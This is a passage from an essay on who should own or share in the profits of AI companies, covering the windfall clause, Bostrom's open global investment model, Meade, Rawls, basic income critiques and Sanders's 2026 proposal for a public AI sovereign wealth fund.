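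O'Keefe admitted that the report had not dealt with this argument adequately. But Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the best long-run tax on capital in Judd's model can be well above zero. A firm that earns more than 1% of the world's output is also probably earning far more than it needed to attract its investors. Taking part of that excess should discourage less investment than taxing ordinary savings. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the public has paid for much of the basic research and training behind AI and can fairly ask for some of the return.

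The incentive argument doesn't clearly favor sharing income over sharing ownership. A clause that takes half of a firm's largest profits lowers investors' returns, while a public fund can buy most of the company at the market price without lowering them. The risk then, as Kornai identified, is that a government owner will keep paying for failures.

Private owners may not discipline firms much either. Bostrom notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, mostly through shares bought with other people's savings.

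Pressure from investors is a better reason to expect AI companies to be efficient than to expect them to be safe, because investors who punish waste may also punish caution. Bostrom imagines a publicly traded AI company having to explain on an earnings call that it gave up billions of dollars because it saw a 40% chance that its models were conscious. He offers this as one reason AI companies have preferred to stay private, with investors they chose themselves.

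### Property-owning democracy

A third argument is that spreading the ownership of capital also spreads power, because nobody then has to depend on a small class of owners. The British economist James Meade applied this idea to automation in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He imagined a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" in which machines did most of the work in the profitable industries, so wages fell and many people ended up as servants to a handful of extremely rich owners.

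Meade considered several remedies. Unions could push up wages, but employers would then hire fewer people. A welfare state could tax the rich and support everyone else, but the high tax rates would discourage work and investment. He preferred to change who owned property. In a property-owning democracy, the government would tax large inheritances and help people with little wealth build up savings, so that most households received income from capital as well as from work. He also wanted the state to own part of the nation's capital and use the returns for everyone.

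In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade proposed that the state own about half of the country's capital and pay out the return as a "social dividend", while private managers kept running the companies. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalization". Britain's postwar governments had done the reverse, taking over the management of industries while compensating the former owners with interest-bearing debt. Meade's proposal is therefore important support for sharing AI's income without sharing control. But he wanted the public to own about ten times the percentage that OpenAI has discussed, across the whole economy.

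The American philosopher John Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from Meade. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he compared five economic systems and rejected three as unjust: laissez-faire capitalism, a socialist command economy and welfare-state capitalism. He objected that welfare-state capitalism can guarantee everyone a decent minimum while a small class keeps "a near monopoly of the means of production", which can let that class dominate politics as well as the economy. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and education from the start, so that people can deal with one another as equals instead of receiving help after they have lost out.

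Rawls accepted one other system, liberal socialism, in which society owns the firms but they compete in markets under a democratic government. He thought the choice between the two should depend on a country's history and political traditions. He counted holding personal property as a basic right but did not extend that right to owning means of production. So his theory permits either widespread private ownership of AI companies or social ownership of them.

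Rawls's argument gives little support to plans that only pay out income. A windfall clause would leave the firm's owners in the position he objected to, however generous the payments were. O'Keefe and colleagues share some of his concern, warning that great wealth could bring lasting, disproportionate political influence. But their schedule would reduce that wealth only moderately, since it always leaves the firm more than half of its profit before tax. Altman's 2021 levy comes closer to a property-owning democracy, because citizens would receive 22% of every large company over ten years, although they could sell their shares.

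Letting people sell their stakes is a serious problem if AI does all the work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines "universal basic capital", which gives each person a right to part of the income from capital. In a fully automated economy, people's relative incomes would depend only on the distribution of capital in the long run. The paper concludes that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, because they would otherwise lose their effect on inequality. The payments would rise with the total stock of capital, so they would not need to be adjusted for growth.

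A holding that people cannot sell is barely private property in the usual sense, because its owner, much like a member of a common fund, has a right to the income but cannot dispose of the asset. Meade instead proposed letting people sell and using inheritance taxes to counter new concentrations of wealth. Inheritance taxes seem too slow for AI, where a founder can make a fortune in a few years and may not leave it to anyone for decades.

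### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom defends private ownership mainly as a way to reduce conflict between countries. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI, the host country's government regulates them, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. He considers the present situation an imperfect version of this model, so part of his advice is to resist changes such as nationalization.

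In the version with a single American company, the company would list its shares and encourage foreigners, including rival governments, to buy them, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The American government would set safety standards and could stop the company from releasing a dangerous product. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

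The promise would be harder to break if the company put many of its data centers abroad. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. No single country could stop the company, but a large enough group could do so if the United States seized their shares.

Shareholding would give a rival country a legal way to gain from American AI, and so a little less reason to race against or sabotage it. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also have a personal interest in protecting the company from seizure. Bostrom considers their support an important strength of the model.

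#### Why build on property law

Bostrom argues that existing property law is more dependable than a new international institution. Roosevelt and Churchill's 1943 and 1944 agreements on atomic research included a commitment to continue full cooperation after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Even a ratified treaty gives way in American courts to a later, conflicting act of Congress. Shareholders have better protection, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign owners can sue.

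This protection can be slow. Bostrom cites the seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, after the discovery of gold, as an example of a broken treaty. The Sioux won compensation under the same Fifth Amendment, but only in 1980. The amendment also does not protect shareholders from ordinary taxes on profits.

If owning property is safer than being promised a payment, the public also has a reason to want shares. A global trust that held shares in an AI company could ask a court for compensation if the American government took them, while a trust waiting for a treaty payment might have no such claim. Bostrom's legal argument therefore supports public shareholding about as well as private shareholding, and he would like charities and sovereign wealth funds to be among the investors.

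#### Whether the model would be more equal

Bostrom compares open investment with an American nationalized project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would own nothing. Open investment is therefore more equal by this measure.

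The nationalized project looks more equal than open investment if we compare how much the richest 1% would own. They own almost half of the world's wealth, and would presumably own at least that much of a company open to all investors. In the nationalized project, no 1% of humanity could own more than 24% of the total. If Americans kept 95% of the project's gains and divided the other 5% equally among everyone on Earth, its Gini coefficient would also fall to 0.91, about the same as under open investment. Bostrom points out that governments would tax private profits too, which would spread those gains further.

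Control could be much less equal than income. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that voting rights should ideally be widespread too, but the model does not require it.

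#### The limits of the model

Bostrom says he does not hold the proposal with great conviction, and he acknowledges many weaknesses. People in poor countries would have very little influence. China might continue its own AGI projects even if it owned American shares, since the United States could still refuse to sell it the most capable systems. Ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, so officials might have to work inside the company. He intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, after which people might need a new form of government.

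The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different objection, summarized in *open global investment comparisons and critique*, that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and by the time of the exchange it was seeking a valuation of $170 billion.

Bostrom answered that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He suggested responding to their conduct with praise and blame instead. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%. This is a reasonable defense of keeping promises to investors, but a weaker defense of making new ones now, when governments already know about the risks.

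Those promises also set Bostrom apart from defenders who say that sharing income leaves room for later reform. O'Keefe and colleagues leave governments free to tax or take over an AI company. Bostrom wants governments to give up much of that freedom, and he wants influential people to own shares partly so that they will oppose any attempt by governments to take it back. If his model worked as intended, it would be hard to replace with public ownership, even though he presents it as temporary.

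### A capitalist road to communism

Some thinkers on the left have defended private ownership as a way to leave capitalism behind. Van der Veen and Van Parijs (1986), in *A Capitalist Road to Communism*, argued that a rich capitalist country could reach communism without passing through socialism. Erik Olin Wright quotes their definitions in *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*. Under socialism, workers collectively own the means of production and people are paid according to their labor. Under communism, everyone's basic needs are met, and what a person receives doesn't depend on how much they work. This definition of communism concerns only how people share the product, so it leaves open who owns the means of production.

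The way to get there is an unconditional basic income, paid from taxes and raised as the economy becomes more productive. In a country with an average income of $80,000 and a flat tax that funds only the grant, a 25% tax rate would give everyone $20,000 and let them keep 75 cents of each extra dollar they earn. A 90% rate would give everyone $72,000 and let them keep 10 cents, so few people would take a job for the money. *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism* (Van der Veen and Groot, 2024) describes the end point as a grant so close to average disposable income that the distinction between paid work and free time disappears.

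The figures assume that average income stays at $80,000, but people might work and invest much less at a 90% tax rate. The country can therefore raise taxes toward that level only as fast as technology allows it to produce plenty with weaker incentives.

According to a review, *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), Van Parijs argued in *Real Freedom for All?* (1995) that capitalism provides better conditions than socialism for a high basic income. His support for private ownership depends on that comparison, so the same reasoning would favor public ownership if publicly owned AI companies could pay for a larger basic income.

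Wright (1986) had already replied to the original article in *Why something like socialism is necessary for the transition to something like communism*. He argued that investors would move their capital abroad as soon as a country adopted a generous grant, which would destroy the tax base. Even if the government kept the capital from leaving, investors could cut investment at home until voters gave up on the policy. A mixed system, with the state controlling much of the country's investment, could work economically but would always be politically insecure. Wright thought only a socialist society could keep raising the grant.

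His conclusion assumes that a socialist state need not become authoritarian and that productivity would keep rising under democratic socialism. He believed both claims but acknowledged that he had not defended them in the article, and he conceded that if either was false, the mixed system might be the only feasible option.

Van der Veen and Groot returned to the idea because automation may bring about a society without labor, and because welfare capitalism has become more unequal and less favorable to basic income. A later version appeared in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* as *Unconditional basic income and the post-labor world* (2025). If AI can do nearly all the work, it hardly matters that high taxes discourage people from taking jobs, which removes one of the main objections to a very large grant.

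Wright's objection still applies, because it is about investors. A company cannot easily move a data center it has already built, so a government could tax it heavily for some years. But the company could build the next one in another country and serve the same customers from there. So a single country could raise the grant only as far as investors would tolerate, unless other countries with enough chips and electricity imposed similar taxes.

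Wright later became more hopeful about basic income. In *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*, he argued that it could move a capitalist society toward socialism by freeing people from the need to take a job and by supporting community services that neither the market nor the state provides. It would also give workers an "inexhaustible strike fund". But he began by assuming that the grant would not discourage investors, which set aside his own 1986 objection. Also, a strike fund gives workers bargaining power only while employers still need their labor.

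## The case that sharing income protects private ownership

Many socialists doubt that payments made under capitalism can lead to a better system. They argue that plans for sharing AI's income protect private ownership of AI companies. In a causal version of the argument, the payments make people less eager to change who owns the companies. In a framing version, a long debate over the size of the payments makes people forget that ownership could change at all.

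Nobody on the left appears to have published a critique that names the windfall clause. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* came from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Haydn Belfield objects in an unpublished 2019 paper, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, that the clause fails to address monopoly power. Anyone making the left's case has to draw on older arguments, mostly about basic income.

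### Marx on distribution

The oldest of these arguments is in Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875 about the draft program of a new German workers' party. The draft called for common ownership of the instruments of labor and a "fair distribution" of the proceeds. Marx thought it was a mistake to focus mainly on distribution. He pointed out that capitalists also call the existing distribution fair, and that it is hard to say what other distribution would be fair as long as they own the land and machines.

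Marx wrote that how people share out consumer goods is "only a consequence of the distribution of the conditions of production". Under capitalism a few people own the land and capital, and most people own only their ability to work. Profits and wages follow from that. If workers owned the land and machines together, a different distribution would follow. Marx called it "vulgar socialism" to discuss distribution as if it were independent of how production is organized.

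In the imaginary firm with 100 shares, a contract to donate half the profit halves the founder's income, but the founder keeps the same number of shares and so gets the full income again if the contract lapses.

Marx overstated how closely income has to follow ownership. Private investors own most companies in both Denmark and the United States, yet incomes after taxes and benefits are far more unequal in the United States. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that when a government or a contract moves income away from owners, someone has to keep enforcing the arrangement, because the owners have both the money and the motive to undo it. For example, OpenAI's investors could gain the nonprofit's share of future profits without seizing it, because the company could negotiate away the profit cap.

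Marx objected to a political program that made the size of people's shares its main concern, not to sharing itself. His cooperative society would set aside part of its product for schools and health services, which he expected to grow, and for people unable to work, before dividing the rest among individual workers.

### Basic income and the market

Jäger and Zamora Vargas (2023), in *Welfare for Markets*, apply a similar criticism to basic income. They describe it as a market-friendly alternative to the postwar welfare state, which provided services such as schooling and health care free or at low cost. A government that provides services has to decide what people need and arrange for someone to produce it, while one that sends cash can leave both to the market.

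*Why These Leftists Oppose Free Money*, an interview with Steinmetz-Jenkins, explains how the idea of a guaranteed income spread. It dates the American shift to the early 1960s, when economists had begun to treat poverty as a lack of money instead of a problem of work. In 1962 the free-market economist Milton Friedman proposed a guaranteed minimum income, paid through the tax system, in *Capitalism and Freedom*. Parts of the left accepted the idea later, as factories closed and unions shrank. Van Parijs saw a grant as a way to offer social rights without the old attachment to the labor movement.

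Zamora Vargas sums up the change by saying that the state once acted on production and now acts only on distribution. He cites Marx's remark about vulgar socialism, and the American writer Harry Braverman, who argued that the left had been so intimidated by the scale and complexity of modern industry that it gave up on controlling it. That left only a dispute over "how we share the existing cake". The AI industry, which trains its products in billion-dollar data centers, is likely to intimidate people even more.

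Jäger offers two explanations for Silicon Valley's interest in basic income. First, many technology companies depend on casual workers in cities with high rents, and a public grant would help those workers pay the rent while their wages stayed low. Second, the founders dislike intermediaries, and cash grants bypass them. Chris Hughes, a cofounder of Facebook, joined the board of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends unconditional payments to poor people's phones. Mark Zuckerberg has said that basic income comes from "conservative principles" rather than the idea of a larger safety net.

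Reviewers on the left drew different lessons. Jacobin's *How Universal Basic Income Became the Pessimist’s Utopia* (2023) took basic income's wide appeal as a sign that thinkers on both sides had changed their view of the market. Alexander's review, also titled *Welfare for Markets*, concluded that basic income is not a useful demand for the left.

Who supports a policy is weak evidence of its effects, though. Friedman's small grant and a socialist's large one could affect workers in opposite ways. Jäger himself concedes that a generous basic income would give workers more bargaining power by letting them leave their jobs, and that the American pandemic checks briefly did this. He expects companies to block a generous version because they still need workers. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would no longer have that reason, and owners might support large payments.

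### Which objections apply to the windfall clause

The objection to cash applies only in part. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a windfall paid out entirely as basic income would probably do too little for public goods, which benefit everyone but which few individuals would pay for. A distributor could fund free clinics, which would take health care out of the market much as the postwar welfare state did. It would still matter who decides what people need. O'Keefe and colleagues list having the public elect some or all of the distributor's managers as one option, but two of their three sketches give experts a large role.

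The point about low wages hardly applies to the windfall clause. A firm owes large sums under the clause only if it earns unprecedented profits, and by then low-paid jobs may be disappearing. The objection to cash applies more to universal basic compute, since most recipients would sell their allotment in a market that AI companies dominate.

The argument about production applies fully to windfall clauses, because the public receives money after the company has decided what to build and whom to sell it to. Furendal (2024) makes this argument about AI in *Collective ownership of AI*. Furendal notes that many Silicon Valley business leaders say they support basic income or free access to computing power, but that as long as investors own the technology, citizens "can only react to or try to circumscribe" the important decisions.

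Furendal doesn't conclude that private ownership has to end. A government could offer its own AI models at a fixed price, pay prizes for inventions that it then makes free to all, encourage worker cooperatives, or buy shares for a citizens' fund. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling if AI companies become powerful enough to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy.

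### The causal version

Set out step by step, the causal version runs as follows.

1. People press for public ownership of AI companies mainly when private ownership leaves them worse off, or when they fear that it will.
2. Payments from the companies' profits, or a believable promise of payments, relieve the hardship and the fear.
3. The payments also give recipients a reason to protect the profits.
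4. Owners give up control only under strong public pressure.
5. So the payments make a change of ownership less likely.
6. Public ownership would be better than private ownership with payments.
7. So the payments do harm that their advocates should weigh against the good.

The 2020 report on the windfall clause contains much of the best support for the first five steps, and it presents the effects as advantages. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in the shorter 2019 paper that payouts would "decrease the risk" of popular pressure for "drastic responses" to the new economy, and in the full report that payouts would "eliminate a potential catalyst" for such pressure. They argue that people whose standard of living holds up are less likely to do something destabilizing.

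They don't say which responses they have in mind. Some of the research they cite is about unemployment and terrorism, which no one would object to reducing. But they also cite "Machiavellian Privatization", a 2002 paper by the economists Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti that clearly describes the mechanism a critic would point to. In the paper's model, a government that fears redistribution gives middle-class voters enough shares in privatized companies to turn them against left-wing parties, whose policies would lower the value of the shares.

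O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar point in explaining why a firm might sign. Governments may be less likely to "excessively tax or expropriate" a signatory, and people who expect to benefit may put "political pressure" on governments to leave it alone. Other countries would probably be angry with a government that nationalized a firm committed to sharing its profits worldwide. They also note that citizens would have to weigh the benefits of breaking up a monopoly against receiving a smaller windfall.

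The promise could have this effect long before anyone received money. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the clause to calm people's fears about AI even if a windfall is very unlikely, at little or no cost to the firm. They estimate that a firm signing in 2019 would have given up $649 million in expected value. If the promise did head off demands for public ownership, that would be a small cost for a company that might one day earn trillions.

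#### Effects in the other direction

The same report gives reasons to expect the opposite. A firm that pays out much of its profit has less money for lobbying, which makes it easier to regulate, and charities funded by the windfall could lobby on the other side. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that signing might invite nationalization, because politicians could take it as a sign that the firm expects colossal profits and make the firm a "central target" if they decided to capture those profits for the state.

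Payments can also give workers more bargaining power. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that baseline financial stability has this effect, and Wright had the same idea when he compared basic income to a strike fund. Jäger, however, doubts that the pandemic checks did much for collective action. A worker with savings can hold out for a better job without joining a union or demanding public ownership.

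The research on share ownership that O'Keefe and colleagues cite is mixed too. A study of customer-owned companies that converted into ordinary stock companies found that the new shareholders became more supportive of right-of-center policies. But a study of seventeenth-century England suggests that owning financial assets gave people a reason to support replacing dictatorial rule with a more democratic government. Shareholders support whatever makes their shares valuable, which sometimes includes radical change.

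Both studies are about people who own shares, so they apply more directly to Altman's 2021 equity fund or to accounts for children than to a windfall clause. A person who gets a check from a windfall distributor, or uses a clinic it funds, may not know which company the money came from.

#### How much calm the payments could buy

The size of the payments matters a great deal. Suppose a public owner took over the firm on behalf of ten billion people without compensating its previous owners, ran it badly enough that profits fell by a fifth, and shared the profits equally. The table compares what each person would get per year, ignoring taxes.

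| | Firm earning $5 trillion | Firm earning 20% of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Payment under the windfall clause | $49 | $1,825 |
| Payment under public ownership | $400 | $4,288 |
| Extra money from changing owners | $351 | $2,463 |

Without the clause, people would gain the full amount in the second row by switching to public ownership. The clause reduces that gain by about 12% in the smaller case and 43% in the larger one. Most people would still be better off with public ownership, unless it reduced profits by about 90% in the smaller case or two-thirds in the larger one. People motivated only by money would therefore have little reason to stop at a windfall clause.

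Most people don't make such calculations, and may lose interest in politics once they can pay the rent, but $49 a year is too little to cover anyone's rent. Payments of $1,825 would transform the lives of the world's poorest people, but those people have almost no influence over who owns an American company. The same payments would do much less for an American who had lost a salary, and that person could vote for a candidate promising to nationalize the firm.

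A national fund would protect owners better than a global clause of the same size, because it would concentrate the money on the voters who could change the law. OpenAI's reported offer has that aim, but at $6 a year per person it is far too small. Any calming effect on voters would have to come from the hope of larger payments later.

#### Whether the calm would be bad

People can accept that payments weaken the demand for public ownership and still favor the payments. Bostrom, for example, counts shareholders' resistance to nationalization as an advantage.

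If critics use the argument against payments themselves, it also implies that people who had lost their jobs would have to stay poor so that they remained angry enough to demand a reform that might never come. Jäger and Zamora Vargas don't ask for this. Jäger prefers public health care and job guarantees to basic income, but those would also relieve hardship and might calm people just as much.

Governments have tried to use welfare in this way. In 1883 Otto von Bismarck's government introduced sickness insurance for German workers, partly to draw them away from socialism. The Social Democrats kept growing, and by 1912 they were the largest party in parliament. But by then they had also become much more willing to work within the existing system, and some historians credit social insurance with part of that change.

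#### What would count as evidence

A good test would compare people who receive money from AI companies' profits with similar people who don't, and ask both groups who should own the companies. Asking only whether they lean left or right would not be enough, since voters choose parties for many reasons. Ordinary basic income experiments would not settle the question either, because their recipients have no stake in a particular company's profits.

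Researchers could test the effect of a promise more cheaply with a survey. They could tell half the respondents that AI companies had signed a binding windfall clause, tell the other half nothing, and compare support for public ownership. An effect that faded within weeks would matter much less than one that lasted until an election.

Lobbying records would also help test the causal version, which would gain support if a company cited its profit-sharing agreement when opposing a tax or a takeover and legislators gave the same reason for voting no. Evidence that recipients later demanded larger payments or voting shares would weaken it. No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, so nobody can collect this evidence yet. A deal on the 5% stake would provide the first case, because Congress would then have to decide whether to drop the more demanding plans.

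### The framing version

The framing version doesn't need anyone to receive a payment.

1. A public debate can deal with only a few questions at a time, and the plans on offer largely determine which ones.
2. A plan to share income leads people to ask how large the share should be, who should get it and how to collect it.
3. All of these questions take it for granted that private investors own the company.
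4. People who spend years on such questions, and seldom hear others, come to regard private ownership as a fixed fact.
5. People don't try to change what they regard as fixed.
6. So the plan protects private ownership, even if nobody sets out to defend it.

The first three steps are plausible. Supporters and critics of the windfall clause have spent years debating the payment schedule, who should distribute the money and the remedies for breach, all of which they can discuss without asking whether the firm should have private owners. The fourth step is a psychological claim, and it needs evidence that people lose sight of the alternative.

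#### Setting the question of control aside

O'Keefe and colleagues give a section of their report to the objection that the windfall clause "undesirably leaves control of advanced AI in private hands". They say they are sympathetic to this objection, and accept that the clause could worsen the imbalance of power between AI companies and everyone else. They leave open the question of who should control advanced AI because they consider it more complex than the question of who should benefit.

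An economist who estimates the future profits of AI companies can set aside the question of who should own them without endorsing the status quo. A proposal is different, because carrying it out can make some forms of ownership harder to adopt later. The windfall clause's authors say it would make expropriation less likely, so even if their arguments are neutral about ownership, their recommendation favors keeping it private.

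Settling the question of money before the question of control also creates a problem. They want firms to promise money early because a company with windfall profits, which they describe as one of the most powerful agents in the world, could defeat a tax. Such a company could resist a change of control at least as fiercely, so their argument for settling the money in advance also applies to control.

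A detail of the legal design also supports the critics. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a clause under which the distributor would hold bonds that converted into shares when a windfall arrived. If those shares carried a majority of the votes, Delaware law could require the directors to seek the highest price for control of the company. Making the shares nonvoting was an easy way to avoid this. They treated control as a legal complication to avoid, though they did so to keep the clause enforceable, not to defend the owners.

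#### Whether naming expropriation treats property as natural

The passages on expropriation are hard to reconcile with the framing version. O'Keefe and colleagues warn firms that governments might end private ownership, so they can hardly be treating it as a fixed fact. A firm that signs a windfall clause to reduce the risk of expropriation knows that its property depends on political decisions.

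The same passages therefore support the causal version and weaken the framing version, because they portray private ownership as vulnerable and offer a way to protect it. The clause's defense of private ownership may be a good reason to object to it, but that is a different objection from saying that the clause makes private ownership seem natural.

A critic could fairly reply that the word "expropriate" takes the owners' side, since it describes public ownership as a risk to the firm. But the passage explains why firms might sign, and avoiding that risk would be one of their reasons.

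Elsewhere in the report, the discussion of public ownership is more balanced. O'Keefe and colleagues considered it an advantage that the proposed Sovereign Automation Fund would let people share control as well as money. But they expected intense opposition if a government took the shares by law, because of "a perceived violation of liberal international norms against expropriation". In a note to this passage, they mentioned that the British Labour Party was proposing to transfer shares in thousands of large companies to workers. They added that a windfall clause might one day distribute its money through a similar fund.

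They call public ownership expensive, legally difficult and unpopular, but never unjust or impossible. Such judgments can still help make private ownership seem natural. If enough experts call a reform unrealistic, politicians may not propose it, which makes the prediction come true.

#### Whether ownership dropped out of view

For AI, the prediction now looks wrong. Within about six years, an American president had welcomed public stakes in AI companies and a senator had proposed a compulsory one. Some socialists thought even that was too timid. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) complained that the companies "would remain in private hands", and Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) called for a movement against AI itself. Years of proposals for basic income, windfall clauses and dividends did not stop people from arguing about who should own AI. They may even have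 encouraged the argument, since asking why the public should share in the profits can lead people to ask why it shouldn't also own part of the company.

A more modest version of the framing argument may still be right. People can discuss public ownership at length and still treat it as a way of getting money. One headline, for example, gave the dollar value of OpenAI's reported 5% offer, though it remained unclear whether the shares would carry votes. *Democratising AI* avoids this by separating the sharing of profits from the sharing of decisions about AI, which makes clear that a plan for one does not achieve the other.

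Advocates of income sharing could also point out that private companies came to dominate AI only recently. According to Furendal, universities produced most notable AI models until the mid-2010s. In 2023, companies released 108 foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products depend on, while universities released 28. The main reason was cost. Google's first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost about $900 to train in 2017, while Gemini Ultra cost roughly $190 million in 2023. Governments have paid for projects on that scale before, including the Manhattan Project and the moon landings. Private companies lead in AI because they raised the money, and a reader who knows this is less likely to think that AI has to belong to them.

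Critics of market thinking can end up reinforcing it. Reviewing *Welfare for Markets* in Boston Review (2023), Simon Torracinta argued that its authors focus so narrowly on basic income, and doubt so strongly that it could challenge the market, that they make the market "seem both natural and inevitable". Similarly, a critic who insists that every payout must strengthen private ownership overlooks the possibility that recipients could use the money against the owners.

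The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* asks whether socialism can offer a distinct way of life instead of "just a fairer share of what capital has already made". It argues that socialists usually treat technology as a neutral tool that better institutions could take over. A publicly owned AI company might keep the same products, data centers and reasons for replacing workers as a private one. Debating ownership can therefore distract from what people want AI to do, much as debating income can distract from ownership.

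## The case for compulsory public shareholding

On June 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public take half of each big AI company, whether or not the companies agreed. In a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI companies had built their products from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations without permission or payment. He concluded that the public had a claim to the wealth and to a say in what the companies did.

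Altman met Sanders two days later and said he liked the general idea but not the 50% figure. On June 18 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate.

### Which companies would owe the tax

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four kinds of business count: AI data centers, the chips and other equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, and AI services. A company provides AI services if it develops, distributes or sells a model whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4 in 2023.

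The definition covers far more than the labs that Sanders named in his essay. A chipmaker such as Nvidia would owe half its AI business, and so would a company that only rents out large data centers. This is why estimates of the fund's size differ so much. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, got $7 trillion by counting all the covered companies at current valuations. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini business, and got a little over $1 trillion.

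Most of the $7 trillion would therefore come from companies other than those three, and Sanders's argument about training material fits many of them poorly. Chipmakers, for example, did not copy novels themselves, though they have profited from customers who did.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. That is very little time compared with the roughly two years AT&T took to break up its telephone business after agreeing to do so in 1982. The separated company also could not belong to an entity in any other business. Read literally, this rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

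### Half of the enlarged company

A "50% tax on stock" could mean two things. A company with 100 shares might create 50 new ones for the government, which would then own 50 out of 150, or a third. Or it might create enough for the government to own half of the new total. The looser wording in a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* leaves room for the smaller figure, but the bill itself does not. It requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all shares "immediately after the tax has been paid", and it requires the company to pay in newly issued shares. If x is the number of new shares, then

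x ÷ (100 + x) = 1/2, so x = 100

The table applies both readings to the imaginary firm whose founder holds 60 shares and whose other investors hold 40.

| | Before the tax | With 50 new shares | With 100 new shares, as the bill requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund's stake | 0% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Founder's stake | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Other investors' stake | 40% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Fund's part of a $1,000 profit | $0 | $333 | $500 |

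The fund's $500 equals what the public would get if the company signed a contract to donate half its profit. But the fund would also have half the votes, and it would still own the shares if the company stopped paying dividends.

The company has to give the fund shares in the same mix of classes that its existing shareholders hold. This matters where founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder has 20 shares with ten votes each and outside investors have 80 shares with one vote each. If the fund received 100 one-vote shares, it would have 26% of the votes and the founder would keep a majority. Under the bill, the fund gets 20 ten-vote shares and 80 one-vote shares, which give it 50% of the votes.

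The same rule would apparently end the OpenAI Foundation's sole right to appoint OpenAI's directors. That right comes from a special class of stock, and the fund would receive as many of those shares as the Foundation holds. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had fought to keep that right with the Foundation, but the bill overrides company charters.

A company that underpaid would owe a penalty in stock large enough to raise the fund's stake to at least 60%, so its private owners could lose control. The penalty for failing to file a return would be $1 million, a trivial sum for firms of this size.

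### Who would vote the shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. One would represent labor, one would know how to run a large public fund, and others would have experience in AI, privacy and public safety. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years, could hold no AI stock, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

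The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as it could to each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. Ordinary directors owe a duty to the company and all its shareholders, whoever chose them. Private investors would lose some legal protection as well as half their stake.

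In his essay, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each board and the power to block harmful decisions. Half the votes would not always produce that result, because in most American companies the candidates with the most votes win the board seats. Private investors often don't vote all their shares. If they voted only 80 of their 100 shares and the fund voted all 100 of its own, the fund could elect every director. If one founder controlled nearly all the private votes, the two sides could tie. In Delaware, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect replacements, so the fund might have to bargain for its first seat. The bill would be clearer if it fixed the number of board seats the fund gets.

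### The payment of about $1,000

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less the cost of running it. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million Americans. On the same terms, a $1 trillion fund, Bruenig's figure, would pay about $146 per person, and OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake would pay about $6.

Congress would have to approve the payment and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. The valuation is optimistic because it comes from prices that investors paid for companies they expected to control. Shares might sell for less if half of a company's directors served other goals.

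In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah points out a further difficulty. AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise revenue. If it sold 5% of its holding every year and received no new shares, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. It would almost immediately lose the power to block a shareholder vote on its own.

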